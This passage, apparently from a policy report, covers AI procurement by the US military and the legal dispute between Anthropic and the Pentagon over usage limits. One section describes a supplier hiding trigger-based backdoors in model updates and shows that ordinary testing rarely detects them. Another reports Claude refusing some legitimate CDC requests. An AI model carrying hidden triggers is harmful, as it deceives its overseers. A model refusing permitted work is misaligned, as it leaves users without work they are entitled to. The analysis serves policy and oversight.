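All of these clauses burden suppliers, especially small companies. Withholding $2 million would be a nuisance to a large contractor but could leave a start-up unable to pay its staff. A company whose main asset is a set of model weights may not want to give anyone a copy. CSIS acknowledges that existing intellectual property terms can put smaller firms at a disadvantage, and notes that the ministry's ten largest suppliers already receive 39% of its procurement budget. The suspension of CMMC's second phase shows that American officials take the same objection seriously.

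This is a good argument against some clauses, particularly those that impose the same paperwork on every company regardless of risk. It is weaker against performance tests, because the government can remove much of the supplier's risk by paying for a larger test. With 400 vehicles per terrain, the finder with a true recall of 0.93 had a 15% chance of passing on every terrain. With 1,600 per terrain and a pass mark of 1,461, its chance would be about 98%, and the air force would be about as well protected as before. The air force could also pay in stages, so a small company would not have to wait for most of its money.

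A measurable test may help new companies, which lack the record of government contracts that buyers often rely on. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to issue guidance on accepting references from commercial work and on other ways to judge bidders when a requirement has little precedent, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. If a start-up's system finds 380 of 400 vehicles in snow, on footage it has never seen, the air force has better evidence than a list of past customers would provide.

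## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over usage limits

A contract can also limit how the customer uses an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let the Pentagon use it for most military work, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to bar it from defence work. Since then, one court has ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon, under different statutes.

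### The contract and the two forbidden uses

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account of the facts. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and treated most of the history as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. That July, CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

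Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always banned the two disputed uses. The ban was only contractual, and Anthropic could not block a forbidden use or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov included software that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not intervene.

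The Pentagon does not seem to have regarded these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving all its staff access to AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage limit. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

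On 9 January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to drop its limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

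Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that some uses were beyond what current technology could "safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, that it supported all lawful national security uses apart from the two exceptions. The government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors.

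Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Central Command was by then using Claude, through Maven, in the war with Iran. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition.

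### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, which A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* describes.

| | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both public orders | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
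| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Permanent injunction, with terms in a separate order | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, which is very different from an open argument about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that courts should defer to its predictions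 about security.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Henderson dissented.

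The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the wider bans are no longer in force. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Judge Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The parties dispute whether the government could go further than ending the relationship.

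Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing by the full court that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to narrower threats. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably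 rehear it.

### What "any lawful use" removes

A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause can no longer decide which lawful uses of its model to allow. Suppose a contractor wants Claude to choose targets for the loitering munition described earlier. Anthropic's policy forbids this no matter how well Claude performs in tests. Under the new clause, the contractor may use Claude this way if the law allows it, and American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons.

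Several other limits remain, but most are easier for the government to change than a supplier's ban would be.

| Limit | Effect on the two disputed uses | Who can lift it | Could a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's usage limit | Bans both | The supplier | Yes, as a contract term, if the supplier learns of a breach |
| Constitution and surveillance statutes | Restrict surveillance of Americans | Congress, for the statutes | Yes, if somebody can show that the surveillance affected them |
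| Directive 3000.09 | Requires tests and senior reviews of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, which can also waive the reviews | Probably not at a supplier's request |
| Sections 1061 and 1533 | Require notice of those waivers and assessments of major AI systems | Congress | Unlikely; Congress would have to apply pressure |
| Safeguards in the model or its software | May block a request | Whoever controls the software | Only if the contract requires the safeguards |

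The word "lawful" also leaves a gap. The directive on autonomous weapons is an internal rule, so a unit that skipped the tests it requires would break Pentagon policy but might still be using Claude lawfully. The supplier would then have no clear grounds to object. A contract could close this gap by requiring compliance with the directive's 2023 text, which would also protect the supplier if the Pentagon later weakened the directive.

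Even a clear breach could be hard to stop. The usual remedy in a government contract dispute is money, and a supplier that cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model may never learn of a breach.

### Can a usage limit stand in for a test?

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". The company believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given how serious a mistake could be.

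A developer's judgement is evidence, because the developer has trained the model and seen it fail in many settings. But neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have published an error rate for Claude in either disputed use. General benchmarks are of little help. Kane and Chaudhry cite one on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it dates from 2025, and recalling facts is very different from identifying a missile launcher.

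Without test results, a usage limit is a sensible precaution, like a manufacturer's warning that a product is unproven outside certain conditions. But it is a crude substitute for a test. A commander cannot learn from it how often the model would be wrong, or whether the model works better in the desert than in a city. The limit also stays the same when a better model comes out.

The parties could have turned the ban on autonomous weapons into a test requirement. For example, the contract might have let Claude choose targets for a munition in one kind of terrain after 2,995 trials there without a failure, the number needed to show 99.9% reliability. The permission would lapse whenever the model changed. The Pentagon would run the trials, so no company would have a veto over an operation, and Anthropic would get the evidence it thought was missing. The parties would still have to agree on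 the required reliability and on how closely the trials resembled war.

This would not work for mass surveillance. Tests could check one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But its broader objection was that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. The ban on surveillance is therefore mostly a judgement about what governments should do, and Anthropic's technical knowledge gives the company no special authority to make that judgement. Congress is better placed to decide, and the Senate committee's draft ban on AI surveillance was an attempt to do so.

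### Who should judge a lawful use

The Pentagon's central argument is about authority. According to CGTN (2026), when the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's leaders. The Justice Department added that the company had no right to a contract, especially on terms that did not serve the Pentagon's needs, according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026).

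The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold technology or attach conditions to it can endanger an operation even if the supplier means no harm. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is accurate, though, the arrangement would have been unworkable for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile. The crew might also not know whether using their gun counted as "lethal autonomous warfare".

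But a use can be lawful even if the model is not good enough for it. An air force could lawfully use the vehicle finder in snow, where it misses 70% of vehicles. The Pentagon can therefore answer Anthropic's argument only if its own tests settle whether Claude is reliable enough. According to the court record, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before operational use, and Anthropic does not run or supervise this work. That gives the Pentagon some support, but its binding manual on AI tests does not cover models like Claude. The department has a good claim to judge Claude's reliability, but it has not published the standard it would apply.

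The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, keeping or dropping the two bans would have made little practical difference to either side in the short run. They were arguing mostly about future models and about who gets to decide.

### The "black box" argument

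The government's legal case depended on a different risk, that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. Michael's memo of 2 March warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a "black box controlled by a hostile party". In a declaration two weeks later, he said the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then shifted its argument to updates, which Anthropic could in theory poison before delivering them.

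Testing offers limited protection against that. Suppose a supplier trained a model to give bad advice whenever a request contained a certain phrase, and the phrase appeared in one ordinary request in a million. If testers ran 10,000 ordinary requests, their chance of coming across it would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

A deliberate search for hidden triggers would work better but might still miss one, so some trust in the supplier is unavoidable.

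The district court noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the government's trust in the supplier as the only difference. The government based its distrust on Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and the press, and on a report that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Judge Lin also doubted that the distrust was genuine, because agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in April.

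At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On that view, good test results may not help a supplier much. The Pentagon could exclude Claude even if it passed every evaluation, because the tests cannot rule out sabotage by a company the Pentagon distrusts.

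### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The court papers describe that deal only through a leaked memo by Amodei, who runs a rival company. He called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused both of lying about the issues. In March he apologised for the memo's tone and said it was out of date, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

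A safety layer is usually software that checks requests or answers and can block some of them. It could be stronger in practice than Anthropic's limits, because it works without anyone having to discover a breach and go to court. But it can check only what passes through it. If an analyst asks a model to match a list of names with travel records, the software may not be able to tell whether the names belong to foreign agents or to ordinary Americans.

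Technical safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. A military customer would want the power to switch off a filter that blocked legitimate requests during an attack, and the supplier could challenge this in court only if the contract required the filter to stay on.

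The January order limits the terms any supplier can obtain. If the Pentagon followed it, every contract for AI services has allowed any lawful use since July. A supplier could still ask for a clause in which the Pentagon promises to obey surveillance law and its own directive on autonomous weapons. The supplier would then have a contract claim if the Pentagon broke that promise. Unlike Anthropic's two bans, however, the clause would not forbid anything that existing rules allow.

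### From one supplier to eight

On 1 May the Pentagon authorised more companies to supply frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry report that the number rose from one to eight.

This makes the Pentagon much less vulnerable to any one company's terms, bankruptcy or technical failure. It also weakens suppliers' bargaining power, because a company that insists on a limit can expect to lose the work to one that does not. NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts over a "pattern of conduct" adds to that pressure.

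More suppliers also means more testing. The summariser test described earlier took 250 hours of expert work for each new model. If a supplier released four models a year, testing them would take 1,000 hours. Eight such suppliers would require 8,000 hours a year, or roughly five experts working full time, to check one task. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not added the staff to match.
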